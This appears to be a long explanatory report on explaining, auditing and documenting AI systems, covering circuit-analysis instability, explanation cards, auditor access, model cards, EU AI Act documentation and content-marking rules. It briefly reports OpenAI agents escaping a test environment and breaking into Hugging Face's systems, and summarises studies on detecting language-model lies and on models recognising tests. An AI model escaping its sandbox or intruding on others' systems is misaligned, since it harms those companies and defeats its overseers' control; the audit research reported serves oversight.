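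Mahale's filing rule applies only to the most common claim. A company may file that claim if the claim's share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. The study uses tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The ten analysts fail at every tolerance because their most common claim has a share of only 50%. At least eight would have to agree for the claim to pass. An 8–2 split would pass only at the 0.20 tolerance and would still have a flip rate of 0.36.

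For GPT-2 small, the claim flipped in 73.2% of pairs, and the most common claim had a share of 41.1%, far below the required 80%. A simpler version for people affected by a decision had only two possible claims, but it still flipped in 39.5% of pairs. It also failed the 80% rule, because its most common claim had a share of 72.9%.

Agreeing on one setting in advance would not have solved the problem:

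| What all analysts hold fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Replacement for a switched-off connection | 70.1% |
| Measure of whether the circuit does the task | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The replacement value and the way of altering the sentence together accounted for most of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either one barely changed the flip rate. Fixing circuit size reduced the flip rate most, though more than a quarter of pairs still differed in which layers were identified as responsible.

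The software maker could apply the same rule to a simpler explanation. Suppose it uses 24 analyses to find the main reason for the applicant's rejection, combining two attribution methods, three ways of removing a fact from her CV and four samples of runs. If the employment gap is the main reason in 21 analyses and the missing payroll system is the main reason in the other three, the gap has a share of 87.5%. The software maker could file that explanation at a tolerance of 0.20 but not at 0.10.

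A regulator using this rule need not decide which settings are right, which Mahale presents as an advantage. But the regulator would still have to judge whether the list of settings is complete, because the company filing the claim draws it up and could leave out settings that give conflicting results.

### How much the multiplicity study proves

The study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. Mahale plans to repeat it on another small model, Pythia-160m, but has not reported those results.

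The flip rate also depends on the program Mahale chose to turn circuits into claims. Changing the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits kept the rate between 70% and 77%, while leaving size out of the claim lowered it to 57.3%. Every version of the claim describes where the circuit is. A claim about what the circuit does, such as "it finds the name that appears only once", might have been more stable.

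Another weakness is that every combination of settings counts equally, whereas real analysts would probably favour a few popular settings and agree more often. Over half of the surviving results also used the same measure of success, out of four, because most circuits failed the other three.

At equal sizes, the circuits the method found led to different claims in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for circuits made of random connections. The method therefore finds something real about the model, but not consistently enough to meet the filing rule.

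#### Different circuits may do the same work

Two circuits can share few connections and still carry out the same computation. If that is true of the circuits being compared, the flip rate would mostly reflect which of several equivalent circuits the software happened to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour without error, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations.

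Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They looked for circuits in five models that had to copy a sequence of tokens, using four groups of tokens from rare to common and a mixed group. Three runs per group in each model gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found for only one group also helped with the others. A core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. The researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

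Mahale replies that circuits doing the same work should get the same examples right. His circuits had similar success rates, but their successes overlapped little more than chance would predict. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

This reply is only partly convincing. A third of the circuits had ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time. If the test is which of two names a circuit ranks higher, that is close to chance, and two circuits choosing at random would have a kappa near zero. Such circuits should fail the sufficiency test before anyone compares them. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. Their kappa was still low because they rarely made the same mistakes, which is weak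 evidence that they work differently.

The two studies may both be right, since Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs while Mahale varied the analyst's settings. Even if the objection is correct, the filings would still be inadequate for an audit, because an authority that received "early layers" from one analyst and "late layers" from another would not know that the two circuits performed the same function unless someone had tested it.

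### Explanations that people can act on

Even if every analyst agreed on "early layers, distributed", the applicant could not use that explanation. Orgad and colleagues judge whether an explanation is actionable by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. By that standard, the employer's letter about a second payroll system is precise but fails in testing. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour or fix its errors when they have an explanation.

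*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that explanations come with a card stating what readers may conclude from them. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, which assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. If the bank's model is complex, both assumptions may be false, and she has no way to know whether they are.

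A card would give the range within which the advice holds. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual *x*<sub>C</sub> stable if there are limits *l* and *u* on either side of it such that

$$f(x)\ge t \quad\text{for all } l<x<u$$

where *f* is the model's score and *t* is the score needed for approval. They prove that a counterfactual with such a range tells the reader something about the model's behaviour. It tells them nothing if it has no such range and the same change also fails to work for similar applicants. The card has to give the size of the range, because a very narrow one is of little use.

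One example is a card for a simple model trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutsche Mark. It advises a loan applicant to save 100 DM, and adds that more savings are fine and that housing and other credits make no difference. It also says that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and few people would guess that this could lose them the loan. A new job or more dependants could also change the result, the card warns.

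A second card is for doctors who use SHAP values, the feature scores based on Shapley values. In one example, the SHAP value for age was higher for older patients, but raising one patient's age alone lowered the predicted risk. The card would plot the largest and smallest changes in prediction among the 50 most similar patients. If these are far apart, the doctor should not read the SHAP plot as the effect of age.

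Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply cards containing the information they owe deployers under Article 13, and that deployers could use these cards to write Article 86 explanations. They have not tested the cards on users, and their examples cover only models that use tabular data. A program can read the exact decision boundaries from a simple decision tree, but for a language model, the software maker can only test many versions of a CV and report what it tried.

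A card for the payroll applicant could show that closing the gap raises her chance of a result other than "reject" from 33 to 70 in 100, with a range of 66 to 73 across three ways of closing it. It could also state that the tests covered only this advertisement and this version of the software. She cannot change a past gap, so these figures would mainly help her contest the rejection. To help with her next application, the software maker could also test whether adding a line about childcare changes the result.

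### Reviewing interpretability findings after publication

Explanation cards help readers of a single explanation, while *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the research behind explanation methods. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

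They propose continuous review on a shared platform, where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and corrections too small for a paper, and comment on any study at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into written guidelines for auditors. Each guideline would have its own page, which researchers could revise, with the evidence for and against it. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn people following any claim that depends on it.

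Lan and colleagues already recommend that analysts run their method on a random model to check that it finds nothing, test random examples instead of favourable ones, and report failures. They also recommend that analysts who alter activations try several kinds of altered prompt, and that those who rely on a sparse autoencoder's feature check whether it fails to activate when the concept is present.

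Some researchers worry that standards would discourage new methods or come too early in a fast-moving field. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that meeting them should not count as proof of quality. The platform does not exist yet, and they have not shown that enough researchers would use it. Mahale's results suggest that a guideline prescribing one setting would achieve little, so guidelines should require analysts to report how much their claims vary across settings.

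For a private model, outside researchers can take part in such a review only if the company lets them in.

### What access an outside auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of its activations, weights and architecture. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data and internal test results. In practice, developers decide what access auditors get, and often grant only black-box access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels that could make this requirement more precise.

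How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' access, size, and number of queries or transcripts.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors, while access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference between groups is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

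In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score and hidden layers improved detection, because a false answer is harder to disguise when the auditor can see the computation behind it.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers scored 0.90 on average. Auditors with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, so extra access does not guarantee that an auditor's method will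 work on new cases.

Real investigations can have much less access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

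To check whether the recruiting software penalises employment gaps, a regulator would need the full prompt (including the standing instructions), the exact model version and settings, and permission to run thousands of altered CVs. It would not need the language model's weights. It should run the CVs itself, because it could not tell from reported recommendations alone whether they were genuine. If the model provider instead files a claim about a circuit, an analyst outside the company needs the weights and the analysis code to repeat the work and see whether they reach the same claim.

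## Documenting a model so that others can use the record

A regulator can rerun the payroll applicant's screening only if someone recorded the model version and the full prompt in a form that other companies and authorities can find and interpret.

### Cards, datasheets and risk reports

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card states the model's version, intended uses and known limitations. It also reports test results, broken down by group, and describes the data behind them.

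In the invented payroll case, suppose the software maker tests its product on 1,000 CVs and its recommendation matches an experienced recruiter's for 92% of them. The figure is 94% for the 900 CVs without an employment gap and 74% for the 100 with one. An employer that saw only the average would have no reason to check rejections of people with gaps more carefully.

Many developers don't write a model card. An analysis of Hugging Face, where developers share models, found that only 44.2% of the models had a card, and that those cards varied widely in structure and content (cited in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

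A system card describes a model and the safeguards and settings that its developer releases with it. Large developers use system cards to report safety tests, such as Anthropic's experiments on whether its models recognise that they are being tested. The language model's own card can't cover the effect of instructions that the maker of the recruiting software wrote later, so the software maker would have to describe that effect in its own system card.

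Risk reports are narrower. The developer assesses whether its model could contribute to severe harm, such as an attack on infrastructure, and explains why it considers its safeguards adequate. These reports are mainly useful to governments and safety researchers, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to find anything in them relevant to her case.

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, with questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling, and the uses to avoid. A datasheet for the 2,000 past assessments in the software maker's fine-tuning data would list the recruiters or firms that wrote them, the jobs they concerned and the instructions the writers followed. If those instructions were to mark down career breaks, a reader could suspect them as the source of the penalty before anyone retrained the model to test it.

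### Component lists that software can read

A person has to read all of these documents, which is impractical for a company that uses hundreds of software components. SPDX is an open standard for listing components in a form that programs can process. Developers first used it to track software licences. Version 3.0, released in 2024, added fields for AI models and datasets.

Every item in an SPDX list has an identifier, and standard relationships connect the items. The software maker's list might record that version 5.1 of its product depends on version 3.2 of the language model, and that the fine-tuned version was trained on a dataset called "assessments-2025". Other fields record the model's settings, test results, limitations and energy use, and whether the developer used sensitive personal information in training.

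If the model provider finds a fault in version 3.2, a program can search thousands of such lists and identify every product that depends on that version. This works because the identifier and the relationship have fixed meanings. Limitations are harder to search because developers describe them in their own words. A program can find the limitations field, but it may not recognise that "less reliable for atypical careers" and "penalises employment gaps" describe the same problem.

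A component list also describes a version of the product, not a particular screening. To connect the two, the software maker has to log the model's identifier, the settings and the full prompt for each application. The identifier is only useful if it always refers to the same model. For a model that customers download, the developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. Customers who use the model over the internet don't have the file, so they have to trust the provider not to change the model without changing its identifier.

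### What EU law requires of general-purpose model providers

The AI Act has separate documentation duties for general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform many tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 53*, the provider of such a model has four duties:

1. Prepare technical documentation for the authorities.
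2. Give information to companies that build the model into their systems.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Annex XI lists the minimum that providers must document for the authorities. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, this includes the main design choices and the reasons for them, how the provider obtained and selected its data, how it checked that data for bias, and how much computation and energy it used. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also include their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

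Companies that build on a model receive much less information. *Annex XII*, as published by the European Commission, requires at least the model's tasks, licence, architecture and number of parameters, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of its data.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk. If the recruiting software runs on such a model, the software maker may receive no Annex XII documentation but can examine the model's internals directly.

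#### Who sees each item

Most large providers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Providers outside the code have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance in another way.

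The code's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who may see each item: the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), the national authorities, or the companies that build on the model. The table applies the form to an invented model with 73 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens of text. The last column shows what the separate public summary must contain.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public summary |
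|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 73 billion | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion | Not required |
| Amount of training text | 12 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | Not included | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Computation used in training | 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations | About 10²⁴ operations | Not included | Not required |
| Categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with further detail |
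| Methods of cleaning and preparing data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only steps on copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No | Not required |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No | Not required |

The form requires the size of the training text to be stated to two significant figures for the AI Office but only one for national authorities.

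The two "No" entries are awkward for the software maker. From December 2027, its technical documentation has to include tests for discriminatory effects. It can run those tests on the model's outputs, but the form does not entitle it to learn what the provider did about bias in the training data. It also doesn't receive the evidence that would help it confirm which model it is using.

The software maker can reasonably ask for more than the form contains. Article 53 requires the provider to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The form therefore looks like a minimum, although Article 53 also protects the provider's trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the software maker can complain to the AI Office under Article 89.

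#### How authorities get the documents

Signatories must make the items meant for other companies available without waiting for a request, but authorities have to request the items they need. If the Austrian authority investigates the recruiting software and wants the language model's documentation, it goes through the AI Office, which then requests it from the model provider. Under the form's rules, the request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items that the authority strictly needs. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that signatories must keep the documentation for at least ten years, which would cover a dispute as long as the Vienna credit case.

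The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. It must set a deadline and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 92*, it can also evaluate the model itself. To do so, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model's programming interface or source code.

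The second power matters more for the accuracy of the record. A provider can complete its form by writing "we tested for bias and found none", but readers cannot tell from the form whether the tests were any good. Experts with access to the model could repeat the tests.

### The public summary of training content

Everyone can read the training-content summary, including the applicant. It follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage of training, from initial training on a large collection of text to later fine-tuning. It doesn't cover documents that a product retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them. Providers of open-source models must complete it too.

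The level of detail depends on the source. Suppose the invented model's 12 trillion tokens consist of 9 trillion the provider collected from websites, 2 trillion from public datasets, 0.7 trillion from a licensed news archive and 0.3 trillion generated by another AI model.

For the website text, the provider names its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), gives the collection period and describes the kinds of site. It also lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content collected, so a provider that collected text from 2 million domains lists 200,000. A small company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

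The provider has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type, such as text or images. With 2 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 60 billion tokens. The provider could therefore leave a 50-billion-token collection of job advertisements unnamed, but would still have to describe its smaller datasets in general terms.

The licensed archive requires the least disclosure. The provider states that it has licensed text data, but need not name the publisher. The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know, since they signed the contract. That is fair for the publisher, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which newspapers the model was trained on. For the generated text, the provider names the model that produced it, if that model is on the market.

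The total amount of training text appears only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. One model in the middle range could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

The software maker's 2,000 past assessments may not appear in any public document. The model provider never had them, and its summary covers only the data it used for its own training. A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model, and must then summarise the data it added. But the Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes a provider when its modification uses more than about a third of the original model's training computation, and fine-tuning on 2,000 short texts uses far less. The assessments belong in the software maker's technical documentation, which goes to the authorities and not to the applicant.

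#### How well the first summaries followed the template

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. They had to publish summaries for newer models on release, but the Commission could not yet penalise them for failing to do so. The search predates enforcement, so providers may have published some since.

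They did find four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, which they scored on 242 points, each given 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted by importance. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss research project, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33.3% and 24.5%. In reply to a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. However, Microsoft had not labelled the document as an AI Act summary, so the low scores may partly reflect criteria it was not written to meet.

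The scores measure how well a company completed the template, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders learn much. Bria AI, which makes an image generator, scored 87.0% and 94.7%. It reports using only licensed data, so the template requires very little from it and most of the points that could have lowered its score did not apply. One evaluator assigned the scores and a second person checked them, so there is no measure of how far two people scoring independently would agree.

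### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 53, but some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For each new model they release, these developers must publish a transparency report with its release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

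Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of those risks and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, so a developer should be able to use much the same framework for both states. But California generally allows 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. A developer could prepare one report for both states if it always worked to the shorter deadline.

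Little of this would help the payroll applicant. Unfairly rejecting people with employment gaps is not a catastrophic risk under California's definition, and neither law requires the developer to describe the model's training data. The thresholds also differ from the EU's. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would have to give the EU its evaluation results, though SB 53 would not require it to report anything in California.

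### How much developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, is the broadest measure of what developers disclose. The researchers score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or has a policy for reporting misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the latest edition, reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 for 13 companies, compared with 58 for 14 companies in 2024.

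IBM scored 95, the index's highest score to date, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places. This makes commercial sense because business customers need documentation and can demand it before signing a contract.

Developers that published their models' weights did not always disclose much else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release weights, averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are more influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30. A software maker that chooses an open-weight model so that it can inspect the internals may still learn very little about the training data.

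Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation used in training, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. They disclosed more about their tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. None adequately reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model may have memorised the answers to questions in its training data, so a software maker choosing a model for its high score on a reasoning test can't tell how much of the score comes from memory.

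#### Why the fall from 58 to 40.69 is hard to interpret

Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has been lost. The two averages are weak evidence for that, partly because they cover different companies. Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new to the index, and all four scored below the average. For the nine companies in both editions, the published scores average about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points, compared with seventeen for the overall averages.

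Even the smaller fall reflects changes in the test as well as in the companies' behaviour. The researchers rewrote the list of indicators for 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that they set a higher standard for several of them. All seven indicators on monitoring after release belong to a new category, and only one of the seven indicators on a model's impact came from the earlier editions. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

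The researchers also gathered the information differently. In 2024, every company submitted a report on itself, and many used it to publish facts for the first time. In 2025, six companies did not submit a report, so the researchers collected public information about them instead. Mistral was one of the six, and its score fell by 37 points. Some of that fall may reflect the missing report, which is itself a loss of transparency but doesn't mean that Mistral withdrew earlier disclosures.

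The decline is clearer where a company stopped disclosing information it had disclosed before. AI21 Labs reported the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although the indicators for computing had barely changed. Meta's fall of 29 points and OpenAI's of 14 are also large enough to suggest a real change, but only comparing the individual indicators could confirm it.

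The total score is a poor guide for someone with a specific need, because every indicator counts for one point. The indicator on rewards for people who report security flaws carries as much weight as the one on the main sources of the training data. A software maker worried about discrimination should look at the indicators on data and risk evaluation rather than the ranking.

### Using one record under several sets of rules

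In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi compared the documentation requirements of eight frameworks from the US, the EU, the UK and international bodies. They found no significant conflicts yet, but this was because the frameworks contained too little detail about the form and content of documents to conflict much. Howell and Ifayemi expected inconsistencies to appear as governments filled in the details.

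The EU then published its documentation form and its training-content template in July 2025, and California passed SB 53 two months later. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order included in the comparison. Howell and Ifayemi had urged governments to agree first on which models their rules should cover, but the EU and California did not agree, and they use different computing thresholds.

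They also warned against agreeing on a form that contains only what every framework already requires. Such a form would be easy to adopt, but its users would learn less from it than from the strictest national form. They wanted governments to start with model cards and datasheets, which many developers already use, and to prioritise detailed guidance on documenting datasets. They added that regulators can cooperate even where their rules differ, for example by recognising each other's assessments. So far, authorities have done little of this for general-purpose models.

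Governments have also tried crosswalks, which are tables that match the provisions of one framework with those of another. NIST has produced them with Singapore, for its AI Verify testing framework, and with Japan, for its guidelines for business. A company can use a crosswalk to find which clause of another framework its answer on data quality is relevant to, but the table doesn't show whether the answer is detailed enough. One clause may require a sentence where another on the same subject requires a 200,000-line list.

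In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Participating companies answer the same questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and transparency, and the OECD publishes their answers. Companies therefore have one questionnaire for all the countries that support the code. But they answer in their own words, so a reader comparing two companies has to judge whether their answers describe the same practice.

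#### Training data in the EU, California and South Korea

Training data is a good test of how much work a common form could save, because several laws require companies to describe it. Since January 2026, for example, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of the datasets used to train them.

| Detail | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
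|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and its type | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets, and their sources or owners |
| Websites | Top 10% of domains by amount of content | Sources of the datasets, with no list of domains |
| Copyright | Steps taken to respect opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected works |
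| Personal data | Whether the provider used data from its own users, and from which products | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Generated data | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it | Whether the developer used it |
| Dates | Latest date of collection, and the crawling period | Collection period, and when the developer first used the data |

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires only an outline of the training data and does not list fields like those in the table.

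The provider of the invented model could satisfy the Korean rule with a sentence stating that the model learned from about 12 trillion tokens of web pages, public datasets, licensed news and generated text. All three laws have roughly that sentence in common. A form limited to it would omit the list of 200,000 domains that the EU requires, so owners of large websites could no longer look up their site. It would also omit the name of the news archive's owner, which California's wording appears to require and the EU's template does not.

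A form with every field from all three laws would leave out nothing they require, and the provider would have to collect the facts only once. This would save considerable work, because most of the effort goes into establishing where trillions of tokens came from. But publishing the whole form everywhere would disclose more than any one law requires, which few companies are likely to do voluntarily. The provider could instead keep the complete record internally and use a program to produce a separate document for each law.

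One record can serve both filings only if it preserves the differences in what each law counts. Under the EU template, providers report the size of their training data after filtering. California's law does not specify a stage, so a developer could report the amount it originally collected. A provider that collected 30 trillion tokens and kept 12 trillion could report either figure in California but only the second in the EU. The unit can change the number even more. At an average of 1,200 tokens per document, 12 trillion tokens are 10 billion documents, and either could count as the number of "data points". The provider therefore has to store each figure with its unit and the stage at which it was measured. Otherwise, a regulator who compares the two filings may conclude that one of them is false.

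## Marking generated content so that other systems can recognise it

When people share generated pictures and text, the documentation for the model or product that made them doesn't go with them. Someone who comes across this content usually can't tell which model made it, or whether a model made it at all. Article 50(2) of the AI Act therefore requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

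The European Commission (2026) defines four qualities of marking methods in its guidelines on Article 50. A method is effective if it lets people distinguish a system's output from other content. It is reliable if its detector is accurate on unaltered content, and robust if the detector stays accurate after ordinary processing and deliberate attacks. Methods are interoperable if they work together well enough for people to detect generated content whichever company marked it.

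A provider that adds an excellent mark but offers no way to detect it does not comply. Technical feasibility is an objective test, so having few engineers does not exempt a small company from the duty, though the cost of a method is a separate factor under the law.

### Which outputs need a mark

The guidelines exclude software that only ranks existing content or extracts data without summarising it. They also exclude single words, source code and a model's chain of thought. Summaries and substantial rewriting need a mark, but spelling corrections and translations do not.

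In the invented payroll case, a ranked list of the 400 applicants or the word "reject" alone would need no mark, but the written assessment probably would. The exemption for business applications covers only strictly technical output, such as engineering designs, that a limited group of professionals sees and nobody intends to share outside the company. The software maker might claim this exemption, but an opinion about a job applicant would be hard to describe as technical.

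The duty to mark generated content began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The recruiting software went on sale in March 2026, so the applicant's assessment from October did not yet need a mark.

### The Code of Practice and its two layers

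The AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a way that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but it does not prescribe a technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026), published on 10 June 2026, gives them a recognised way to comply. It concludes that no single technique yet has all four qualities for most content that can spread online. Companies that sign the code must therefore usually add both signed metadata, which is attached to the file, and an imperceptible watermark within the content itself.

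| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Image, audio or video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file such as a PDF, 200 tokens or more | Required | Required |
| Text in a file, under 200 tokens | Required | Not required |
| Plain text, such as a chat reply, over 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |
| Plain text, under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |

A short chat reply may therefore carry no mark. The boundary between plain text and text in a file is also unclear, because the Code counts text shown on a website as plain text but text in an HTML file as text in a file, and most web pages are HTML files.

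According to the law firm Morais Leitão's *European Commission confirms the Code of Practice as an appropriate instrument* (2026), the Commission found on 8 July that the Code adequately covers the legal duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that view the next day. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready.

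The Commission lists 95 signatories for the section on providers and 192 for the section on deployers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section, as has Meta, which did not sign the code for general-purpose models. Ashby and Radancy, which sell recruiting software, are also on the list, but xAI and Midjourney are not. Companies that don't sign have to show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but it is not conclusive proof.

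The software maker in the payroll case depends on another company for one of the two layers. It can attach metadata to a PDF itself, but the best-known text watermarks are added while the model generates the text, which happens on the model provider's computers. The Code only encourages model providers to add watermarks for their customers. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, notes that the first draft would have required this of model providers that signed the Code. The final version follows the Act, which places the duty on the provider of the system, so the software maker is responsible for a mark that it may be unable to add.

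### What signed metadata proves

The Code requires providers to use established standards for metadata but does not name one. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and many products display its records under the name Content Credentials. For a generated picture, it works as follows:

1. The image generator writes statements about the file, for example that a generative model made it on a certain date.
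2. It calculates a hash for the picture and for each statement, and lists these hashes in a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate links the matching public key to the signer, which is usually the company that runs the generator and not the person who wrote the prompt.
4. A program that opens the file recalculates the hashes, checks the signature with the public key and checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

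If someone changes a pixel, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record and refer to the earlier one, so a viewer can follow the picture from the generator through each edit.

A valid signature proves who signed the record and that the picture and statements have not changed since, but a company with a valid certificate can still sign a false statement. Missing metadata does not prove that a human made the picture, because many websites create a smaller copy of each uploaded picture and discard the attached record, and a screenshot is a new file that never had one. Some services keep a copy of the record online and use a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find it again.

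Loss of this kind is common. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in the description, which they had to open. A test of one video can't establish how often platforms lose metadata, and this one predates the EU duties. But it shows how little the mark helps if a platform does not display it.

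The Code addresses only part of this problem. Signatories must, where feasible, keep a marked file's metadata when someone feeds the file into their systems, and must prohibit users from tampering with it. The Code only encourages online platforms to preserve it. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) advises companies that buy generative tools to ask whether marks survive their editing and publishing software, and warns that each supplier in a chain may assume another is responsible. Slaughter and May add that it is unclear who would be liable if someone removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it on a platform.

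### How a text watermark works

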